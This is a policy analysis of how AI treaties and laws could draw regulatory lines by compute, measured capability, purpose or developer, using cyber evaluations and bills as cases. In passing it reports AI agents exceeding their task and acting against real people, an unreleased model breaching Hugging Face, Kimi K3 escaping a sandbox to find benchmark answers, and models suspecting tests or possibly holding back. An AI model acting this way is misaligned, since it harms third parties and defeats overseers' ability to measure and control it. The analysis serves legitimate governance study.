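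An expiry date forces a decision, but its effect depends heavily on what happens if the parties cannot agree. Congress let the main export control statute lapse in August 2001, and the President kept the rules in force under emergency powers. A treaty would probably have no such fallback. If its limit expired on a set date, a state that wanted no limit would only have to refuse to renew it. Drafters could reverse this by having the threshold for a ban fall from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP after two years unless the parties agreed on another figure. States that wanted a higher limit would then have to persuade the others, though they might refuse to sign a treaty with such a rule.

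### Formulas and relative limits

Automatic indexing avoids repeated negotiation because a formula changes the limit every year. But the limit could rise or fall, depending on what it is meant to do. Training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a 10^25 limit meant to cover only those models would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 after two years. A limit meant to hold capability constant would have to fall as training methods improved. If they became ten times more efficient each year, the limit would fall to 10^23 over the same period.

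Trends also change after drafters have written them into a formula. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training run should have been almost ten times bigger by July 2026, but Epoch AI still put the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing them. Either way, a threshold indexed to the trend would have risen almost tenfold while the largest known run barely grew.

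Regulators don't have to predict the trend if they use a relative limit, which covers only models close to the current largest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes one way this could work, in which the regulator would identify the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period. The limit would then cover any model trained during that period with at least a tenth as much compute.

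xAI's Grok 3 shows how much such a limit can depend on one company. Before its release, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a one-tenth limit would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok 3 would have raised it ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25. Huawei's Pangu Ultra, at 1.1 × 10^25, would have been well over the old limit but is far below the new one. Of the 25 models on the list with a compute estimate, only six would be above the new limit, although Grok 3's release did not make the other 19 any safer.

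A limit set relative to the largest training run therefore suits a regulator with a fixed staff that wants to examine the most advanced models, but it is a poor way to stop a particular dangerous ability from spreading. If the largest run grows fivefold each year, a limit set at one-tenth of its size would stop covering models as large as today's largest after about 17 months. If a treaty halted larger training runs, the relative limit would become fixed.

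### Forecasts and counts

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast in April 2025 how many models would exceed each kind of limit. The figures below are medians. The rows for fixed limits show running totals, while the last row counts only the models released in each year.

| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
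| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by year's end | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |
| At least a tenth of the largest model's compute, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The 10^25 limit would add about 48 models in 2028, compared with 15 for the relative limit. The relative figure is steadier but still uncertain, with a 90% range of 7 to 35 for that year. A regulator could instead cover models down to about a thirtieth of the largest model's compute, which would add 20 to 24 models a year.

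Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and forecast around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to the 24 in the table. Its low and high scenarios gave about 10 and 80. Both forecasts relied on a database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were in the database. Forecasts for low thresholds are therefore likely to be much too small.

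The forecast can be only partly checked, because Epoch AI's public list of models above 10^25 stops in mid-2025. The list had 33 entries by then, on course for the 45 forecast by the end of that year. Growth looks slower among the largest models. Only two on the list had estimates above 10^26, one of them speculative, against a forecast of seven by the end of the year. The forecast also had two models passing 10^27 by December 2026, but in July the largest known run was only half that size. Those two could still appear, and the forecast's range for 2026 included zero. The forecasters found that their method fitted 2020 to 2023, but they had used data from the same years to build it.

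Secrecy could explain much of the shortfall at the top, since developers have become less willing to publish their training compute. Secrecy is a bigger problem for a relative limit than for a fixed one. If a company keeps its largest run secret, other developers cannot calculate a tenth of it, and the regulator will set the limit too low unless the company has to report the run in confidence.

### Pressure to raise a limit, and reasons to lower it

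Every revision in the computer export table raised the limit. The January 2002 increase began with a letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group. Company representatives told defence officials that servers with 32 Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002, that China was the most important long-term market, and that foreign competitors would capture it if the limit stayed the same.

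The President's report named ten companies as makers of such servers. GAO contacted them and found that by May 2002 only one, Unisys, was producing any. Some of the others had no plans to because they saw no software or customers for such powerful machines. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply because, officials said, industry had made its case informally. In 1998, GAO had reported a similar weakness in the 1996 increase, which relied on a Stanford study that lacked evidence for its claim that the computers were uncontrollable.

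Industry was often right that the limits were out of date. As chips improve, a fixed limit covers more and more ordinary products. A company that loses a sale because of the rule knows exactly how much it lost, but it is harder to identify a weapon that a foreign laboratory designed sooner because the limit was too high. Military uses of computers between the old limit and the new one did not become less dangerous when those computers became common, yet GAO complained that the President's report barely analysed these uses.

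AI thresholds have the same imbalance, and algorithmic progress makes it worse by giving governments a reason to lower a threshold that developers will want raised. Raising the threshold relieves companies that are already complaining, while lowering it imposes costs on companies that had planned around the old figure, and the rule may never get credit for the harm this prevents. Protests from companies and foreign governments have already helped to defeat one AI threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled certain models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the US government announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

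An agreement could reduce this bias by setting separate thresholds for routine reporting and for bans. The reporting threshold could rise as the number of models grows, while raising the ban threshold would require every party's agreement. A technical body might be allowed to lower the ban threshold on its own authority, after publishing its evidence and notifying developers with training runs under way. States would worry that a rival could use that power to stop a competitor's project, so they would probably insist on a right to object. But if a single objection could block a reduction, lowering the threshold would again require consensus.

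## Using measured capability as the line

Governments have to keep revising a compute limit because compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. They could instead test the model and base legal duties on the results. A capability threshold does not become outdated as training methods improve, because a model that can break into a defended computer network crosses it however little compute its developer used.

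### From a harm to a duty

Suppose a drafter wants to prevent attacks that shut down hospitals' computers. The drafter first describes an ability that would let someone carry out such an attack, such as breaking into an organisation's network without a skilled person's help. The drafter then chooses tests for that ability, sets a pass mark, and defines a duty that begins when a model reaches the mark. The developer might have to notify a regulator, add safeguards or keep the model off the market.

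The tests and the pass mark are still proxies. The tests use a simulated network rather than a real hospital's, and the technology has no natural boundary between seven successes in ten and eight. But a successful break-in is much closer to the harm than a FLOP count is.

Testers can measure a model's capability by the share of tasks it solves, the number of steps it completes in a long attack, or the time human experts need for the tasks it can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, used the third measure when it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. A legislator may find it easier to debate a line drawn at tasks that take an expert one working day than a line drawn at a benchmark score of 70%.

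### How three companies word a line for cyberattack

Developers, not governments, have written the best-known capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. The company may not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

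In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation but did not make them a formal threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) rewrote its definitions that September to identify the threats that call for the strictest measures.

| Framework | What the model can do | Terms left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Reasonably hardened, relevant |
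| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Many, hardened, novel |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks | Significantly, sophisticated |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "Significantly assist" with high-impact attacks, cutting their cost at least tenfold | Significantly, high-impact |
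| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Enough, high-impact, severe |

One difference between OpenAI's two levels is whether the target is "hardened" or "reasonably hardened". Security engineers call a system hardened if someone has deliberately made it difficult to attack, which is a matter of degree. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses broader terms, such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers.

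The tenfold reduction in cost in Google's definition was the only figure in any of these definitions. In principle, researchers could test it by giving some teams the model and comparing their costs with those of teams without it. Google replaced this figure, which was something like a rule, with wording that is something like a standard. The new wording is closer to what people care about, but no test produces a number for expected harm.

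These policies also change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and July 2026, the latest being version 3.4. Google added "tracked capability levels" to its framework in April for some domains. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called this an improvement but found that the framework still relied on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

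### Zero Energy and the "Critical" rating

In December 2026, AISI published results that made OpenAI's wording somewhat harder to apply. The results came from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network AISI had built, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find.

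| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No model had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network, until April. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network and expected it to last much longer, but the Astra models beat it the first time AISI used it.

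OpenAI had already announced in August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its forthcoming Astra model, and on 17 November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. AISI thinks its results support the rating. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, the results show that the models can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, which meets one of OpenAI's two alternative tests for Critical. The other test concerns many real-world systems, so results from one simulated network could not show whether the models meet it.

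The rating could be disputed on the grounds that Zero Energy wasn't fully "hardened". It followed many standard defensive practices, but no security staff were watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no passwords. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also reports that the models ran without the cyber safeguards that apply in public use. Testing without those safeguards is the right way to measure ability, but the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do.

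Tests of one of the same models by Irregular, a security company, show the same problem. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved every task in two categories, network attack and the discovery and use of software flaws, and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Yet Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Its findings are compatible with AISI's because the two used different targets. But if a treaty banned models that could defeat a hardened target, governments could disagree about whether the ban covered this model, with one citing AISI's results and another citing Irregular's.

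A drafter could avoid the word by naming the test, the number of attempts and the budget, but the result would still depend on the budget chosen. If the rule allowed $200 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least half its runs and GPT-6 Astra in at most half, though both models could break in with a larger budget.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite its top rating, but with tighter safeguards. Only approved security users can get a version that refuses fewer cyber requests. How well such safeguards must work is also a matter of degree. The framework requires OpenAI to reduce the risk "sufficiently", and OpenAI decides whether it has. Before the first Astra release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts in OpenAI's own test set to trick a model into prohibited cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

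### Where to draw a line on one hacking test

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Moonshot said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. Three possible pass marks would sort the models as follows:

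| Model | Score | Line at 50% | Line at 83% | Line at 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% | Below | Below | Below |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | Above | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | Above | Above | Below |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | Above | Above | Above |

The widest gap in the scores, between 33.3% and 81%, is only a gap between releases, so it doesn't make 50% a natural place for a line. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more training, and unfinished versions presumably had scores throughout that range.

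A line at 83% would reward Moonshot for the cuts that put the released model below it. A legislator might want that incentive. But the line would also treat the released model like K3, even though the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 did.

The cuts also show that a developer can roughly control a model's measured capability by choosing its training data, much as Nvidia kept the H20 chip under an export limit. If regulators tested only the tasks on one list, the developer could remove the skills needed for those tasks and keep related ones.

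Chance matters near a line as well. Suppose a test had 100 tasks, and a model could be expected to solve 81% of all tasks of that kind. The standard error of its score would be:

√(0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points

In 19 out of 20 such tests, the model would score between about 73% and 89%, so its result could easily fall on either side of an 83% line. With 1,000 tasks the range would shrink to about 79% to 83%. More tasks make the result more precise, but testers have to write them and keep them secret.

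To judge how much harm a model scoring 81% could do, regulators would need to know which flaws it could exploit, how many systems had them, and whether attackers already had other tools that worked just as well. Regulators could not learn this from a more precise score. A model that solved only 20% of the tasks could be more dangerous than one that solved 80%, if the 20% included flaws in widely used equipment.

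AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly ran independent tests of Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work. On the 32-step test The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone directed it to and gave it access.

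That description is more useful to a legislator than 33.3%, because it identifies what kind of victim is at risk. Legislators could also use it to set different thresholds for different duties. If a model can attack a weakly defended business, its developer might have to notify a regulator and plan safeguards. If it can defeat a well-defended network, the developer might be banned from releasing its weights. Developers should have to test an open-weight model before publishing it, including after trying to restore any skills they removed, because anyone who downloads the model can try to restore them too.

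### Passing proves more than failing

A test can easily make a model look weaker than it is. A model that fails a task may succeed with better instructions, extra software or more time. AISI limits one set of cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over several years, and it acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do. It also says GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

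The number of attempts matters too. If a model has a 22% chance of breaking into a network on any one attempt, it will still fail 12 times in a row about 5% of the time:

0.78^12 ≈ 0.05

An attacker with such a model would need fewer than five attempts on average, which would cost less than $800 at $168 an attempt. Regulators should therefore not treat a dozen failures as proof that a model is safe. A dozen successes are much more informative, because a model with less than a 78% chance of success on each attempt at that network would be unlikely to match GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12.

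Supporters of capability thresholds can answer that a test only needs to show whether a model can reach the line, not find the model's limit, and that skilled testers with a generous budget can usually make a serious attempt. An agreement could set a minimum budget and number of attempts, and could start the duty somewhat below the level of ability that causes the most concern. Similarly, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy let the company release a model under ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, though it left the distance to judgment.

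Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as its developer intends, in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models were approaching American levels of such suspicion, after showing almost none until a few months earlier.

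This is a serious problem for tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well under observation may not do so afterward. It is less serious for tests of ability. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, even if it suspected it was being tested. Only a failure is in doubt, because the model might have held back on purpose. The 96% figure does not show that any model did this. Testers can check for it by reading the model's written reasoning, or by training the model further on the task to see whether its score jumps. However, AISI warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

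Test scores can also be too high. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. Its score would have overstated the skill the benchmark was meant to measure, although the escape was evidence of a skill that a regulator would want to know about.

### When a test stops separating models

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that another OpenAI model scored 76% in November. A threshold of 50% would have covered the newer model but not GPT-5, which is how a capability threshold is supposed to work. But once every leading model scores near 100%, the test can no longer show which is more dangerous.

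One remedy is to replace the tasks. *GPT-6 Astra*, from the Italian technology blog noze, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Newer flaws are less likely to appear in training data, so the second result may be a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar software. A rule covering models that score at least 50% would have applied to Astra if regulators had used the old version, but not if they had used the new one.

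An agreement would therefore have to specify a version of the test, or let a technical body replace the test and reset the pass mark. The body could run the same older models on the old and new tests and choose a new mark that sorted them the same way. This would keep the line roughly where it was without a treaty amendment, but only if the body could still run models that scored near the line.

### Testing before release, and before harm

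A compute limit can stop a training run before it starts, but testers can measure a model's capabilities only once it exists. By the time they find a dangerous ability, the developer has the model's parameters, which a thief could copy. An unreleased model can also cause harm directly. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

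Developers can reduce the problem by testing unfinished versions at intervals during training, using compute as a first screen for which runs to test. They can also act on a suspicion, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra in August. AISI finished testing Astra on 13 November, four days before OpenAI published its own rating. Four days is enough for a company to change its plans if it wants to, but a regulator with the power to block a release would need a longer period, fixed in law.

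The tests can be hazardous. In an AISI cyber test that year, AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most of its testing. If an agreement made one laboratory responsible for clearing every model, a similar incident could stop all clearances for weeks. The agreement would therefore need more than one laboratory, or a rule for what happens while testing is paused.

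### Why a rival would believe the result

British and American officials could test Kimi K3 without relying on Moonshot because K3's parameters are public. But GPT-6.2 Astra is a closed model, so AISI needed OpenAI to provide access with the cyber safeguards off. A Chinese inspector would need the same access. Verifying the model's capability would therefore require the United States to let a rival use one of the most capable hacking systems in the world.

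Two governments could reduce the danger by running the tests together in a secure building, on computers that neither could remove, and recording only whether the model had reached the line. Each might bring its own secret tasks, so that neither had to trust the other's. Keeping the tasks secret prevents a developer from training its model to fail or pass them, but the developer may then suspect that the other side wrote them to catch its models in particular.

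Chemical inspectors face a simpler version of this problem, because separate laboratories can analyse parts of the same sample and compare results. AI testers could do something similar by giving several laboratories the same model version, tools and budget. Scores would still vary, so the agreement would have to specify how many laboratories had to agree before the duty began. The joint test of K3 suggests that this is feasible between allies, but no two rival powers are known to have tried it with a leading closed model.

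### Legislating capability: the superintelligence bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

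Which systems the ban covers depends largely on how a court would read these phrases. Under the definition, a system only has to match people, and the summary does not specify whether that means an average adult or an expert. Either way, the bar is much lower than in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already match an average adult across a broad range of written tasks, while a developer could point to tasks they still do badly. Both sides would want this settled before a trial, because an individual who violates the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

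The bill also outlaws systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). These traits are signs that a more dangerous ability may follow, so banning them draws the line some distance before the harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly controls ingredients, but its controls exempt peaceful uses.

Reason objects that AI already in use has the banned traits, even by the sponsors' account, and that the bill would punish people for what later systems might do. The first objection is plausible because the sponsors' summary lists subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks as dangerous capabilities, and an unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face before the bill appeared.

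Critics see such incidents as evidence that the line covers too much, while supporters see them as the reason to draw it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the bill as a way to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control". Casar has argued that it took only four years to get from the first version of ChatGPT to models that nobody could properly control. On this view, the line should cover existing systems.

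The summary describes different consequences for superintelligence and dangerous capabilities, which partly answers the charge of overreach. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but only the removal of dangerous capabilities. The general pause on advanced development would end once the agency had rules and a review process. Moonshot's cuts left most of its model's hacking skill in place, so the law would still have to specify how much of a capability must be removed.

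In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. It would cover fewer systems, but it would also need a threshold, because developers already use AI to write code and run experiments for new models. Legislators could perhaps base the threshold on the share of the work that a system does without a person approving it.

### Agreeing before anyone reaches the line

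The bill's timing is part of its difficulty. If existing products have a banned trait, their owners know exactly what they would lose under the ban. A company or government that isn't sure who will reach a line first, or when, has less reason to oppose it.

Anthropic built its policy on "conditional, or if-then, commitments", under which a model that passes a specified capability threshold must have corresponding safeguards (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Two governments could make the same kind of commitment. For example, if any model breaks into an agreed test network in at least three of 12 attempts, its developer may not release the parameters and must admit inspectors from both countries. Neither government would have to give up anything when it signed, and both could build the inspection system before they needed it.

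A condition like this suits a network test better than a test with a percentage score, because a model either gets in or doesn't, and both sides can recognise which, much as Schelling's soldiers could recognise "no gas". The number of attempts and the budget are still arbitrary, but a dispute about them is easier to settle before any model has succeeded.

Governments would also have to choose whether the commitment takes effect when tests show that a model has the ability, or earlier, when testers can no longer rule it out. The choice could have changed the date for Astra by months, since OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in August and AISI's supporting evidence came in December. The earlier trigger is safer for the public, but it exposes companies to more false alarms, and a developer with a weak model might have to pay for expensive tests to prove it harmless.

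The companies' experience suggests that a commitment agreed early may not last. OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework in the same month that it said Astra might have reached the top level. The revision could make the rules stricter, and companies should be able to use what they learn from a new model. Still, the same company wrote the condition, judged whether its own model had met it and could change the consequences. Anthropic's version 3.4 has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, a subject that any company must consider if it might pause while its rivals continue. A treaty could address this by binding the main competitors to the same condition. It could also require that, once a model came close to meeting the condition, any change to it have the consent of the parties whose models had not.

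## Using purpose, developer or a named model as the line

A capability threshold needs a test that somebody has to write, run and defend. A law can avoid measuring the model by basing its line on the model's use, developer or name.

### Purpose in the EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI, regardless of the model behind them. For example, a company may not build a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet, and an employer may not use AI to infer its staff's emotions without a medical or safety reason. The same emotion-recognition software can therefore be illegal in an office and legal in a clinic, so a FLOP threshold could not separate the two uses.

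The Act also has a category of "high-risk" systems, which are legal but carry extra duties. Most systems fall into it because of their intended purpose, which is the use "for which an AI system is intended by the provider". Officials can find evidence of this purpose in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Like "types and quantities" under the general purpose criterion for chemicals, these documents give outsiders a way to judge purpose. But an AI company writes its own instructions and can leave out an awkward use, while a company holding several tonnes of nerve agent cannot easily explain it away.

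A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the Act moves the duties to whoever gives it one. A company that sets up a general chatbot to filter job applications, which is a high-risk use, takes on a provider's duties. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed those duties until December 2027.

The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An app that advertises undressing people has an obvious purpose, but a general image tool without one may produce the same pictures. Around the start of 2026, users had xAI's chatbot Grok undress people in photographs posted on the social network X, although Grok was not sold for that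 purpose.

To cover such a tool, a drafter has to make the rule depend on whether the developer took reasonable steps to prevent the use. That test is a standard, and it brings back questions of degree, such as what share of attempts a filter must stop.

### Military purposes

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, the best-known attempt to limit military purposes came from a supplier, Anthropic, which refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", a phrase quoted in HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). This is also a purpose test, but American law determines where the line falls.

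In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which prevented contractors from using its models in military work (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A month later a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to a law firm's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

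That argument is a problem for any purpose rule that relies on suppliers to enforce it. Unless the supplier can see what a model is doing and stop it, the limit is only a promise by the customer. A military customer has good reason not to give a supplier that power.

Anthropic's two limits also depend on "mass" and "fully", which are matters of degree. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon system is not fully autonomous if a program proposes targets and an officer approves each one, even if the officer has only a few seconds to decide. A software change could remove the approval step in minutes, and an inspector who had examined the weapon the day before would have found nothing wrong.

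On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write the text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

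The experts will have to decide how much human involvement is enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. Soldiers could recognise that limit more easily than a minimum number of seconds for human review, which is an advantage by Schelling's reasoning. Armies would still argue about whether the ban covers vehicles with people inside.

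### Unforeseen uses and unintended harms

A legislature that regulates AI by purpose has to describe the purposes in advance. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, uses HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025, to show how this can go wrong. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking and healthcare.

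The bill defined "decision" so broadly that posting a job advertisement on social media might have counted as one, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees it. A court might have rejected that reading as absurd, but until one did, a careful company would have had to write an impact assessment for an ordinary advertisement.

Enforcement is also harder than for chemicals. An inspector can see tanks and shells, but the purpose of a general model may be clear only from a user's requests. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that controlling use requires providers to monitor customers and judge their intentions, which makes private companies the gatekeepers. An open-weight model has no such gatekeeper, because people can run it on their own computers.

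The more serious gap is harm that nobody intends. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a model might learn to deceive people during training, long before anyone uses it. Its later users generally couldn't detect this and might be its victims. In the AI Security Institute's cyber test described earlier, AI agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. The institute's purpose was to measure danger, so a rule based only on purpose would have allowed the test. The Chemical Weapons Convention didn't have to deal with this problem, because a nerve agent can't act on its own.

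Rules based on purpose are easier to enforce if they also cover effects. The AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques that have the objective "or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, so officials don't have to prove intent. But they can seldom judge a system's effect until people are using it.

A purpose ban would still be a useful backstop in an AI agreement. It could make a deliberate attack on a hospital network illegal even if the attacker used a model below every compute and capability threshold. But it would do little to stop a laboratory with peaceful aims from building an AI system it could not control.

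### Tests of the developer

A rule about developers can apply before a model exists, because it depends on how much a company earns or spends. Ball and Ramakrishnan want this to be the main trigger for regulating the most advanced AI, and they compare AI companies to banks. American regulators supervise many banks as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs are approved one at a time, because a maker's actions seldom make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory.

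A rule that applies to one model at a time could miss dangers at an AI company that do not come from any single model. A rival might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that check for dangerous behaviour. Two models can also be riskier together than apart, for instance if one is a skilled agent with no special knowledge of biology and the other is weaker but was trained on secret pathogen data.

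Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine models, so a duty to report each new one invites disputes. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found. They also worry that if dangerous abilities triggered regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

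Most existing rules and bills combine a test of the developer with a test of the model.

| Rule or proposal | Test of the developer | Test of the model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | None | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing costs | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Over 10^26 FLOP | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
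| Michigan's HB 4668 | Over $100 million in computing costs for models in the past 12 months | Over $5 million in computing costs | Proposed |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Over $1 billion in AI research spending last year, or planned for this year | None | Sample wording |

A developer can avoid SB 53's main duties by staying below either limit, as chip designers did with the export rule of October 2022. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that in practice such a test would cover only OpenAI and xAI, which had developed the only three models that Epoch AI listed above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026. The real number is probably higher, because several large developers keep their compute secret.

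### Whom a money test misses

Revenue measures what a company sells, which may have little to do with what it is building. Safe Superintelligence, which had no product, reportedly raised $2 billion in April 2025. Such a developer could train a very large model before its revenue reached $500 million. A spending test would cover it much sooner, especially one that counts planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording does.

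But a spending test misses developers that find a cheaper method. Michigan's bill sets its model test as low as $5 million, apparently with DeepSeek in mind. It also adds up a developer's spending over a year so that the cost of earlier experiments counts. New York's legislators considered a separate $5 million test for distilled models but dropped it. CSIS thinks they probably realised that the next cheap and powerful model might not be distilled.

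A company could also split its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than the limit. Courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. Bank regulators, for example, treat companies under common control as one, and California's law counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates together with the developer's own. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies could plausibly be at the frontier.

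Their confidence is harder to justify for a treaty. A military laboratory has no revenue, and its budget may be secret. A government could spread one project across several ministries and universities, and no court would have the power to count them as one developer. A limit in dollars would also allow more research in a country where engineers and electricity cost less. The parties might do better to agree on a list of laboratories, with a duty to add any that begins work on the same scale.

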